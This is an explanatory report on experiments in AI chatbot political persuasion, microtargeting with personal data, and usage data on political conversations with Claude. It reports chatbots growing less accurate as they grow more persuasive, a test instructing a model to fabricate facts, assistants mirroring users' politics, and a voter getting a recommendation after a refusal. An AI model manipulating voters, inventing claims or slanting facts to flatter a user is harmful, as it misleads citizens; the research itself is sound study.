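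This method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, although it is small enough to run on a laptop. Organisations other than the largest companies can therefore build persuasive AI. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were so alike that choosing between them made little difference.

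Of eight prompts, the most effective was an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques well regarded by campaigners did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens and exchanges personal stories. Giving the chatbot information about the person added less than half a point.

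The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that the most persuasive prompts and models also tended to make the most claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This fits the Canadian and Polish results, but the number of claims can't fully explain the effect. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, which at that rate would account for about 1.7 points of the average 9.4-point effect. A prompt that produces more claims may also change other things, such as how confident or well-informed the chatbot seems.

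### The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy

Overall, 81% of the claims in the British experiments were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. But most of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
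| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Training on persuasive conversations | No significant change | +4.9 |
| Instruction to make facts up | No significant change | −2.5 |

Newer models were not always more accurate. In one of the experiments, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, a share about 13 percentage points higher than that of the much older GPT-3.5.

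Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of a chatbot that combined the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personal information. It would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims and about 15 accurate ones, compared with about one inaccurate claim and five accurate ones in an average conversation.

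The evidence suggests that false claims do not make chatbots more persuasive. When two conditions produced the same number of claims, the one with more false claims was not more persuasive. The chatbot told to fabricate information did no better than the one given the ordinary fact-based prompt, though this was a weak test because the instruction only slightly increased the share of false claims. In the American election experiment, the less accurate pro-Trump chatbot was also no more persuasive than the one supporting his opponent. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that AIs are equally persuasive whether they tell the truth or lie. That fits these results, although nobody has yet randomly assigned people to chatbots that differ only in whether they are truthful.

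The false claims look more like a by-product of supplying so many facts. A chatbot that has to find 25 supporting facts instead of five will run out of good ones and start to exaggerate. If so, the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy could weaken as models improve. There are signs that it can, since larger models were both more accurate and more persuasive when the researchers held post-training constant.

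A persuasive chatbot that made no errors would still be a political concern, because fifteen true claims that all favour one side can leave a voter badly misinformed about the other, as with the selective chatbots in the formal models. The fact-checkers scored each claim separately, so they would not have detected this distortion.

### How much remains after a month

A month after their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the experiments by Chen, Kalla and colleagues on immigration policy, a little over half of the effect remained after five weeks.

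Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the effect on candidate preference remained more than a month after the American conversations. But the direct test of persistence, which compares people randomly assigned to the pro-Harris chatbot with those assigned to the pro-Trump one, provides only weak evidence for this. At the follow-up, the gap between the two groups was 26% of its original size, or less than one point, and was not statistically significant.

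The figure of a third comes from a different calculation. The researchers measured how far each person's answer had moved from its starting point, both straight after the conversation and a month later, and found that people who had moved more at first had also moved more a month later. They had planned this analysis in advance, and their simulations show that it can detect a lasting effect that the direct comparison would miss. But a person's answer can change lastingly for reasons unrelated to what the chatbot said. For example, someone who has just spent eight minutes thinking about the candidates may give a more considered answer. About 16% of participants also didn't return, and if their views went back to where they started, the estimate falls to a quarter.

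The British result is therefore better evidence that some persuasion lasts. Effects on policy views may also last longer than effects on views of a presidential candidate, because voters hear about the candidates every day until the election. A single follow-up can't show whether the remaining third of the effect levels off or keeps fading. Conversations in the final week would help a campaign much more than the same conversations in the summer.

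### The comparison with campaign advertising

Vargiu and Nai say that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, and that AI persuasion seems to have much larger effects. The comparison is fair in that changes of 2 to 10 points are large for any political message, but in other respects it favours the chatbots.

Part of the difference arises because the studies make different comparisons. A study of an advertisement normally compares people who saw it with people who did not, whereas the 2.9-point American result compares people who talked to opposing chatbots. One chatbot's effect on the stated presidential vote was about 1.4 to 2.1 points, perhaps twice the effect of advertising. In their replies to the reviewers of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers say that the effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional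 advertisements, particularly in the presidential race. The Canadian and Polish effects are still several times larger than those of advertisements, even when halved to estimate the effect of a single chatbot.

Participants also gave the chatbot more time than most voters would give a campaign. They had to finish the conversation to complete the survey, and an eight-minute conversation lasts as long as sixteen 30-second advertisements. The British participants stayed for seven turns on average, although they had to send only two messages to be paid, which is some evidence that people find these conversations engaging. But they had already set aside time for a survey.

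The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to an AI. Lin and colleagues found signs of larger effects among people who trust AI more, and smaller effects among people who are more involved in politics. Volunteers on survey platforms probably trust AI more than the average voter, which would make the measured effects larger than those in the electorate as a whole.

What people knew about the chatbot also matters. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants were aware that the AI would try to persuade them. But the study's own materials show that in the American experiment, the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and explained its real purpose only afterwards. Voters would not trust a campaign's chatbot in the same way if they knew who ran it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*,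 ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. The results of the election experiments are therefore a better guide to the effects of an assistant that someone has secretly steered than to those of one openly run by a party.

The researchers did not observe real votes. They debriefed participants before the election to avoid affecting it, so the outcome is what people said they would do. Stated intentions are a reasonable guide to voting, but people who have just had a friendly conversation with a chatbot may briefly lean towards its side out of politeness.

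Finally, each participant talked to only one side's chatbot, but in a real campaign both parties could use them. If half of Canada's voters talked to the Carney chatbot and the other half to the Poilievre one, the average voter would move about 0.3 points towards Poilievre, even though each conversation moved people by about 5 points. Much of the effect of rival campaigns' advertising cancels out in the same way. A large net effect would require one side to have far more conversations or a much better chatbot.

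Other differences suggest that real assistants could be more persuasive than the chatbots in these experiments. The conversations lasted only three exchanges, and the chatbots used models that are now several generations old. A real assistant could return to a subject many times over a campaign, if its users let it.

### Whether persuading opponents would polarise a country

These chatbots had the most effect on people who disagreed with their arguments, whereas an echo chamber strengthens views people already hold. Science News describes the chatbots as moving voters towards their less preferred candidate. The effect on how divided a country is would depend on which voters talk to which chatbot.

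If everyone talked to the other side's chatbot, the two camps would move closer together. In Massachusetts, such conversations moved strong opponents of legal psychedelics 14.8 points toward support and strong supporters 5.6 points toward opposition. Giving everyone such a conversation would therefore have narrowed the gap between these groups by about 20 points.

If all voters used the same chatbot, it could reduce polarisation and also change who wins an election. Suppose a candidate's supporters rate the candidate 90 out of 100 on average, and opponents 10. A chatbot that argues for the candidate raises opponents' ratings by 6 points and supporters' by only 1, since supporters have less room to move. The gap shrinks from 80 points to 75. But if the two groups are equal in size, average support rises from 50 to 53.5, which is enough to decide many elections and would be missed by a study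 that measured only polarisation.

The results suggest that if people talked only to their own side's chatbot, their candidate preferences would barely move and turnout might rise slightly. That is closer to what parties already do when they remind supporters to vote. Policy attitudes could shift more, because people have more room to become extreme about gun control than about a candidate they already rate at 100. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, chatbots that validated people's views on political issues made those views more extreme.

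The effects on affective polarisation are small but mostly encouraging. In the United States, which chatbot people talked to made no difference to how warmly they felt towards Democrats or Republicans. In Poland, people felt about 5 points warmer towards a candidate's voters after talking to that candidate's chatbot than after talking to the rival one. In Canada, the equivalent difference in warmth towards the parties was 2 to 4 points. Without a control group, it is unclear how much of these differences came from one chatbot increasing warmth and how much from the other reducing it. The chatbots also had instructions to be positive and respectful, so a campaign that told its chatbot to attack the other side might get a different result.

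The first of these three cases is probably the least likely to happen by itself. In their replies to the reviewers, Lin and colleagues say that getting voters, particularly supporters of the other side, to choose to talk to a political chatbot would be a major challenge. A campaign could more easily reach people who already agree with it, while a company that steered a popular general-purpose assistant would reach supporters of both sides at once.

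## Experiments on whether knowing the person makes a message more persuasive

Suppose a campaign wants the roofer to support a higher top rate of income tax. It could choose the one of ten finished advertisements that works best on small-business owners. It could ask a language model to write a new message for someone who runs a small firm. Or it could have a chatbot talk to the roofer, learn that the real worry is hiring, and respond to that. People call all three personalisation, but choosing a message requires a stock of advertisements and some survey data, writing one requires a profile, and adapting in conversation requires no data in advance.

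The result depends just as much on which message researchers compare the tailored one with. Suppose a generic message raises support by 5 points, a message tailored to the reader also raises it by 5, and a message tailored to a very different person raises it by 3. An experiment that compares only the two tailored messages will show a 2-point advantage for the one that fits the reader. But a campaign would gain nothing by tailoring its messages, because the generic message works just as well.

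### Choosing among finished messages

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested finished messages in surveys, then compared choosing among them by personal characteristics with showing everyone the single message that had tested best. On immigration, targeting was more than twice as persuasive, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The best single message is a demanding comparison, so this is real evidence that matching messages to people can make them more persuasive, though the advantage depended on the issue.

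Using several characteristics, such as ideology, age and moral values, worked no better than using one. "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works," David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News. He seems to have meant targeting on several characteristics. If one characteristic is enough, a campaign may get most of the benefit from knowing, say, which party someone supports, without the psychological profiles that Cambridge Analytica advertised.

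### Writing a message to fit a profile

Language models can write a new message for every reader. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small experiments on such personalised messages, with 1,788 participants in total. In most of them, participants rated messages that a model had written for different kinds of people. For example, it wrote one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet", and extraverts tended to prefer the first.

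The political messages were speeches in favour of climate action, which the model wrote to appeal to different moral values. People who cared more about fairness, loyalty or authority rated the matching speech more highly, but the researchers found no such effect for care or purity. Overall, 20 of the 33 effects they tested were statistically significant.

Nearly all of these results compare messages that fit the person well with messages that fit badly. Only the last experiment, with 297 people, included generic advertisements. People who saw an advertisement for a weekend in Rome written for their personality were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic one. Tailoring made no significant difference for Nike sneakers. The climate speeches were never compared with a generic speech, so the experiments don't show that tailoring improves on a good ordinary political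 message.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, did not test generic messages either. They asked British participants to rate ten political advertisements and measured each person's openness to new experiences, a standard personality trait. People found real Facebook advertisements slightly more persuasive when the style suited their openness. The effect was less than half as large when ChatGPT rewrote the advertisements to suit more or less open readers, and it narrowly missed statistical significance when the older GPT-3 rewrote them.

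The researchers call these effects small, but calculate that matching could persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000, which might decide a close election. They count a person as persuaded if that person rates an advertisement above the midpoint of a five-point persuasiveness scale. People can rate an advertisement highly without changing their minds, so this is a poor guide to how they would vote.

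Telling people about the targeting doesn't seem to undo whatever effect it has. In one of the iPhone experiments, revealing that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities made no significant difference. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of political advertisements targeted by personality.

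*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports a fairer test of AI-written political messages. The 8,587 American participants gave ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote arguments of about 200 words, each on one of four issues. Some were tailored to the reader's real attributes, some to attributes the reader did not have, and some to nobody in particular. A control group read nothing. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to support for the position it argued for.

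| Issue | Right profile | Wrong profile | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On average, the generic message was the most persuasive. Its lead over the message with the wrong profile was statistically significant, but its lead over the message with the right profile could be due to chance. Tailoring to the right profile therefore had no detectable benefit. Without the generic message for comparison, researchers might have mistaken the harm from using the wrong profile for a benefit from using the right one, although even the difference between those two messages could be due to chance. Messages based on nine attributes were no more persuasive than messages based on one.

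Argyle and colleagues got a similar result. Their AI-written messages mostly shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, but customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic one.

Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the iPhone experiments, warned against concluding that AI can't make messages more persuasive by tailoring them. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed. They had tested one model, the July 2023 version of GPT-4, with one style of prompt, and they expected later experiments to find some benefit.

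### Debates with GPT-4, and an 81% rise in odds

Much of the belief that tailoring makes AI more persuasive rests on one experiment. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

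In the main result, the odds of greater agreement with the opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal data than when it was a person without that data. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so an 81.2% rise in odds means a smaller rise in probability.

If 30% of people end up on their opponent's side after debating another person, the odds are 0.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives 0.43 × 1.812 ≈ 0.78. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives a probability of 0.78 ÷ 1.78 ≈ 0.44. The share therefore rises by 14 percentage points, from 30% to 44%.

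The next table repeats the calculation for other, hypothetical starting points. It also adds GPT-4 without personal data, for which the odds were 21.9% higher than for a person.

| Opponent is a person without data | GPT-4 without data | GPT-4 with data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 17% |
| 30% | 34% | 44% |
| 50% | 55% | 64% |
| 70% | 74% | 81% |

Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 with data was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. This is the same result in another form, because 1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644.

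Both figures compare a machine that has data with a person who has none, so they combine the effect of the data with the effect of the machine. Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of the data. Dividing their odds ratios gives 1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49, a rise of about 49% in the odds. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04, but the *Author Correction* (September 2026) fixed a calculation error. The corrected P value is 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. If 34% of people side with GPT-4 when it has no data, the share when it has data could plausibly be between just under 34% and 54%.

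After the correction, the experiment no longer establishes that tailoring worked. But it doesn't show that the data were useless, because the best estimate is still a sizeable benefit and there were only 150 debates for each combination of opponent and data.

Other researchers have read more into the experiment than it supports. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) noted that GPT-4 significantly outperformed people only when it had the data, and inferred that personalisation was "crucial". That does not follow, because GPT-4's results with and without the data did not differ significantly from each other. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, at one point describe the 81.2% as an increase in the probability of persuasion with personalisation, which gets both the unit and the comparison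 wrong.

Human opponents did no better with the six facts than without them, perhaps because they had only minutes to read and use them. GPT-4's writing style barely changed when it had the facts. Salvi and colleagues suspect it raised different issues instead, but did not establish this.

### Three ways to give a chatbot personal data

The largest test of tailoring in conversation is part of the British research by Hackenburg and colleagues, who tried three methods. In the simplest, they put the person's rating of the policy from 0 to 100, and a written explanation of that rating, in the chatbot's prompt. In the second, they trained models on past conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine further items, including age, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. In the third, they gave the same information to the reward model, which picks the most persuasive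 of several draft replies.

Across all three methods, tailoring added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so the gain from personal data was about a twentieth of the total. Instructing the chatbot to use facts and evidence added about five times as much as tailoring did.

Detecting an effect this small takes a very large experiment. If answers have an SD of 25 points, the rule of thumb used earlier for a trial of memory gives about 54,000 people per group, or 19,000 if researchers also measure everyone's views beforehand. Even with that earlier measurement, an experiment with 150 people per group could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. An experiment that small can easily miss a real benefit of half a point. If it does find a significant benefit,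 it has probably overestimated it, because only a large difference would have been statistically significant. This may partly explain why the early studies disagreed.

### Donations and other recent tests

Most of these experiments measured opinions, but *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured how much money people gave away. Participants read six social media posts asking for money for cancer charities and decided how much of a 10-cent bonus to donate. People wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a different kind of person.

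In the first study, with 658 participants, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for posts with the wrong profile. The gain over generic posts was statistically significant but amounted to about a quarter of a cent.

Caffier and colleagues reused GPT-4.5's posts in the second study but collected new human ones. They asked ordinary Americans to write for people like themselves and offered a $10 prize for each of the ten most successful posts. Better human tailoring might explain why a gain appeared, although the researchers found no significant difference between human and AI posts in how much tailoring raised donations.

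Participants did not rate the tailored AI posts as more persuasive than the generic ones. In the second study, they rated GPT-4.5's generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its tailored posts 4.93, and those tailored to the wrong profile 4.55. Hackenburg and Margetts also found that tailoring did not make messages more persuasive than generic ones, but that using the wrong profile made them less so.

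In the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. The texts GPT-4 tailored to each reader's profile changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did. A small model trained on persuasive arguments was more persuasive than the same model without that training. All the models had the reader's profile, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, but having a profile was not enough to make GPT-4 persuasive.

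A study of commercial advertising also hints that AI's advantage lies in good general messages. In one experiment in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), people liked AI advertisements tailored to a personality trait about as much as human ones. In the other, the advertisements used general appeals, such as authority or scarcity, and people preferred the AI version 59.1% of the time. This evidence is weak because the experiments differed in other ways too, and neither compared tailored with untailored advertisements.

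### Why the gains may be small

Tailoring a message can help only if different people respond best to different arguments. Hackenburg and Margetts point to earlier research in which political messages affected most groups in broadly similar ways, so a fact that makes a roofer reconsider will often make a social worker reconsider too.

Suppose there are two arguments for the tax, and each suits half the population. People move 6 points on hearing the argument that suits them and 4 points on hearing the other. If a campaign sends everyone the same argument, opinion moves by 5 points on average. If it always sends each person the argument that suits them, opinion moves by 6, so perfect knowledge adds only 1 point. A profile based on age and party might pick correctly 60% of the time. The average is then 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2, a gain of 0.2 points.

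Demographic data can also lead a model to stereotype people, for example by assuming that a business owner cares most about tax, when many care more about schools. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what a group believes, or reduce a varied group to its most common opinion, and so write messages that put readers off. Models may also combine facts clumsily. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several personality traits at once, it tended to write a sentence for each instead of a message for the whole person, so they decided to give it only one trait.

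In a conversation, a profile may be redundant. If the roofer types "I'd have to let two people go", the chatbot gets more useful information than the roofer's age or education. The chatbots without personal data in the British experiments could also use what people typed, so the 0.43 points measure only what a profile adds to ordinary conversation. Adapting to what a person says could have a much larger effect. It may partly explain why conversations were more persuasive than single written messages, but conversations are also longer and leave room for more facts. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing some people a chatbot's replies to somebody else with the same initial opinion.

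In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 could learn less about participants from what they wrote, because they were arguing an assigned side and not necessarily saying what they thought. If personal data did help there, this could explain why it helped less in the British conversations, where people gave their own views.

### Whether months of memory could do more

The fullest profile in the British experiments held only 11 items, all from a survey participants took just before the conversation. An assistant with memory might know that the roofer nearly lost the firm one winter, distrusts economists and once changed pension plans after seeing a table of figures. Matz and colleagues expect more detailed profiles to make tailoring more effective, and Salvi and colleagues expect data on personality and moral values to do the same.

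In the example with two arguments, an assistant that picked correctly 90% of the time instead of 60% would gain 0.8 points instead of 0.2. The gain is still less than 1 point because it is limited by how differently people respond to the arguments. Memory would make a large difference only if it led the assistant to arguments that strongly persuade one person and hardly anyone else. Knowing someone's personal experiences, which a list of demographic facts leaves out, may make that possible.

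An assistant's memory might also affect how much people trust it. Someone who has had a year of good payroll advice from an assistant may also trust its advice on tax. But Google DeepMind's five-day trial suggests that this trust may come from repeated use rather than from what the assistant remembers.

None of the experiments described here gave a persuader months of someone's conversations. The Rome advertisements came closest in one respect, because they relied on personality scores that were six to nine months old, but a score for extraversion contains far less information than a chat history. The estimate of 0.43 points therefore applies to short profiles, and the effect of long memory remains unknown. To measure it, researchers could recruit people who have used an assistant for months, have it argue for a randomly chosen policy, and let it use its memory with only half of them. A third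 group, whose assistant received only age, party and occupation, would show whether the extra detail in memory made the assistant more persuasive.

Even if memory never improves an argument much, it could help a campaign decide whom to talk to. In the British experiments, the average conversation moved people who initially disagreed by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 points for all participants. That difference of nearly 6 points is more than ten times the gain from tailoring. It arises partly because people who already agree have less room to move, which is also a good reason for a campaign not to talk to them.

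## How people use assistants for politics

In nearly all the experiments on persuasion and flattery, researchers recruited people to discuss politics with a chatbot. The best data on how often people do this on their own come from Anthropic, which publishes statistics on what people use Claude for.

### What share of conversations is political

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an August 2026 newsletter analysis by Free Systems, uses Anthropic's Economic Index, a dataset that sorts anonymised conversations by topic, state and month. In April and May 2026, politics and public records were the main subject of about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, ranking 66th out of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Nearly half of these conversations produced an explanation, more than a fifth produced an analysis or summary, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

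Anthropic then examined a random sample of 250,000 American conversations from the week of 21–27 September. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that the share of conversations touching on politics, policy or social issues is about 11 times the share specifically about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day.

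| What counts | Period in 2026 | Share of US conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly about politics or public records | April and May | About 0.5% |
| Touches on politics, policy or social issues | 21–27 September | 5.75% |
| Specifically about elections or voting | 21–27 September | 0.51% |
| Asks whom or what to vote for | 21–27 September | About 0.01% |
| Touches on politics, broadly defined | 3 November (Election Day) | About 10% |
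| Specifically about elections or voting | 3 November (Election Day) | More than 5% |

The two figures of about half a percent measure different things, so their match is a coincidence. The Economic Index classifies each conversation by its main topic, so a student's request for help with an essay on immigration would probably count as homework. Anthropic's broad measure would count it as politics. That measure would also include the roofer's question about the top rate of income tax, which would not fall under elections or voting.

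An assistant can mirror a user's politics in any conversation about tax or immigration, including the student's essay, so the broader 5.75% figure is the better guide to how often mirroring could happen. The narrower figures are more relevant to direct influence on a vote. For comparison, political posts made up about 7% of a typical Facebook feed in 2020, though the two figures probably use different definitions of "political".

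Requests for a voting recommendation were very rare. A share of 0.01% is about 25 conversations out of 250,000, and EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) describes that share as the upper end of Anthropic's 95% confidence interval. The Economic Index gives a similar estimate of 0.015% (3% of 0.5%). The first estimate covers requests and the second covers what Claude produced, so they don't measure quite the same thing, but it is reassuring that they are so close.

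### How much an election adds

Eleven states held congressional primaries in May 2026. Anthropic published figures for both April and May for the eight that had enough political conversations. In those eight, the share of conversations about politics rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May.

A national news story could have caused the same rise, so Free Systems compared these states with 22 others whose primaries came later. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first, assuming that both would have changed equally without a primary. For example, if the share of politics had risen by 0.10 points in the May states and 0.04 elsewhere, the estimated effect of the primaries would have been 0.06 points. In fact, the share elsewhere barely moved, so Free Systems estimates that a primary raised it by about 0.1 points, or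 20%.

With only eight states, a few unusual ones could produce a difference by chance. To check this, the analysis repeated the calculation for 210 topics, nearly all of which should be unrelated to primaries. Only two rose more than politics did. If primaries had no effect, politics would rank in the top three by chance about 1.4% of the time. Related subjects such as geopolitics and personal finance showed no similar rise.

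The true effect may be larger, because people were already searching Google for primary elections more than usual in April, which makes April a poor baseline. The effect is still small in absolute terms, at about one extra conversation in every thousand. Over the same two months, the end of the tax season cut the share of conversations about taxes by twice as much.

A general election has a much bigger effect, at least on the day. The share of conversations about elections or voting rose from 0.51% in late September to more than 5% on Election Day, 3 November. Free Systems had predicted, from the rise in Oregon's primary, that politics would reach about 0.7% of conversations in November. That could still be about right for the whole month. If elections made up 5% of conversations on Election Day and 0.5% on each of the other 29 days, the November average would be 0.65%.

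The peak matters because persuasion fades, and a slanted answer on the morning of the vote has no time to wear off.

### From conversations to voters

The 0.51% figure is a share of conversations, so the share of people who ask Claude about elections could be many times larger. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users who each have 40 conversations in a week, and 0.51% of those 40,000 conversations, or 204, are about the election. If 204 different people had those conversations, about 20% of users asked about the election that week, but if 20 people had about ten each, only 2% did.

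Anthropic's published shares fit either case. In an exchange with readers, Free Systems acknowledged that nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the political use comes from repeat users, and that the results are specific to the kind of people who use Claude. OpenAI and Google also publish usage data, but with less detail about politics.

In the four days after the British general election of July 2024, Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, surveyed a representative sample of 2,499 eligible voters. About 41% used chatbots, and 32% of those users said they had used one to research current affairs or political issues before the election. That works out to about 13% of eligible voters.

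The figure was lower when the same survey asked people to choose from a list of places where they had found political information in the previous four weeks. Only 9% picked AI chatbots, while television came first with 54% and newspapers reached 27%. Someone who asked ChatGPT to explain a news story might report that as a use of chatbots without thinking of ChatGPT as a source of political information. The figure therefore depends on the question's wording here too, and 13% is best read as an upper estimate for 2024.

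About 40% of respondents said the chatbots had some influence on their voting intentions, and most of those said the chatbots had encouraged them to vote. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, so this is weak evidence of actual influence in either direction.

Chatbot use has grown a great deal since 2024. About half of American adults now use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures from June 2026 in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). So about 21% of adults search with a chatbot, on any subject. Pollsters rarely ask about political use, and no published survey yet appears to measure how many Americans consulted a chatbot before voting in November 2026.

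Such a survey would be more useful than another month of conversation counts. It could also include a question about what people were unsure of, which would test Egorov's guess that people who want one thing but suspect another are the most likely to ask an AI.

### Whether people learn anything

In randomised trials with 2,858 people, Luettgau and colleagues tested whether people get good information from chatbots. In the main trial, 1,147 British participants researched two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy) using either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. Before and after their research, they rated true and false statements about all four subjects on a seven-point scale. The two subjects they had not researched served as a comparison.

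People who learn should agree more with true statements and less with false ones, widening the gap in agreement between the two. This gap widened by about 0.26 points more on the subjects people researched than on the others. The difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02 points, and the results were similar for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a model from the French company Mistral. People using a chatbot finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for those using search.

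The paper's title calls chatbots "as effective" as search, which goes slightly further than the results. The plausible range for the difference runs from −0.09 to +0.13 points, and the researchers had decided beforehand that only differences within 0.05 were negligible. Chatbots could therefore be anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about half more effective. The trial is good evidence that chatbots did not leave people misinformed on these subjects, but weaker evidence that chatbots and search are equally effective.

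Participants also moved towards progressive positions on the subjects they researched, by about the same amount with a chatbot as with a search engine. The shift may have come from the facts they looked up or the way the researchers chose the statements. Without the search group, it would have looked like the effect of a left-leaning chatbot, so studies that only measure opinions before and after people use an assistant can be misleading.

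In another trial, participants whose chatbot was instructed to argue for a randomly chosen side changed their beliefs no more than those who used an ordinary chatbot. Other British experiments found large persuasive effects, but half of the chatbots in this trial would have argued one way and half the other, so their effects could have cancelled out in the averages. The trial covered national policies, on which there is plenty of reliable material online. Chatbots have done worse on practical details of voting, as McQue reported.

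### What voters ask for

Anthropic found that most people who asked Claude about the 2026 midterms wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. Information was also the main use in 2024, when people asked for analysis or explanation in about two thirds of the election conversations that Anthropic analysed during the week of the vote. But in judicial races, ballot measures and other lower-profile contests, people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide.

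This is understandable, because a voter who already knows which party to support for the Senate may know nothing about four candidates for a county court. Assistants could also have the most influence in such contests, judging by how far opinions moved on the Massachusetts ballot measure in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. A small number of requests, concentrated in contests with few voters and little news coverage, could matter more than their overall share suggests.

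NPR followed Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to Trump's movement. For the Senate race, ChatGPT described the Republican incumbent's record on immigration in some detail. It said that the Democratic challenger had published less on the subject, so it had avoided guessing her position from her party. That was careful, but it also means that voters get more detail about candidates who publish more, whatever the voters' own politics.

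Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her ballot in the spring and asked Claude whom to vote for, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?*. Claude declined, but when she then asked it to find well-regarded progressive groups and suggest strategic options, it advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, to help keep out a Republican.

Counts of people asking for a recommendation may be too low. Taylor's second request got her a recommendation without her asking for one outright, and a classifier could easily have labelled it a search for information. Someone who asks for a table comparing two candidates on three issues may also have decided between them by the end of it, and the choice of issues and facts would have influenced that decision.

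Both voters told the assistant their politics. The sample prompt in *Use AI This Election*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, does the same. It introduces its author as a centrist liberal and names three favourite political writers before asking about each race. In tests, a clear statement of the user's politics is what makes assistants mirror those politics strongly. Voters seeking advice may therefore get far more mirroring than the average user, even with memory switched off.

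Voters want some of that mirroring. A libertarian who asks which candidate is the most libertarian should get a different answer from a socialist who asks for the most socialist one. Mirroring becomes a problem when the voter's politics also change which facts the assistant gives, for example if it never tells the libertarian that the recommended candidate voted for a large tax rise. The usage data cannot show how often this happens, because they record topics and types of output, not whether the output was fair.

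### Whether left and right use different assistants

If people choose assistants that share their politics, this sorting could divide voters even if no assistant mirrored its users' views. There is very little evidence on this. Nobody appears to have published a good comparison of the politics of people who use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, or reliable figures on how many people use openly partisan assistants.

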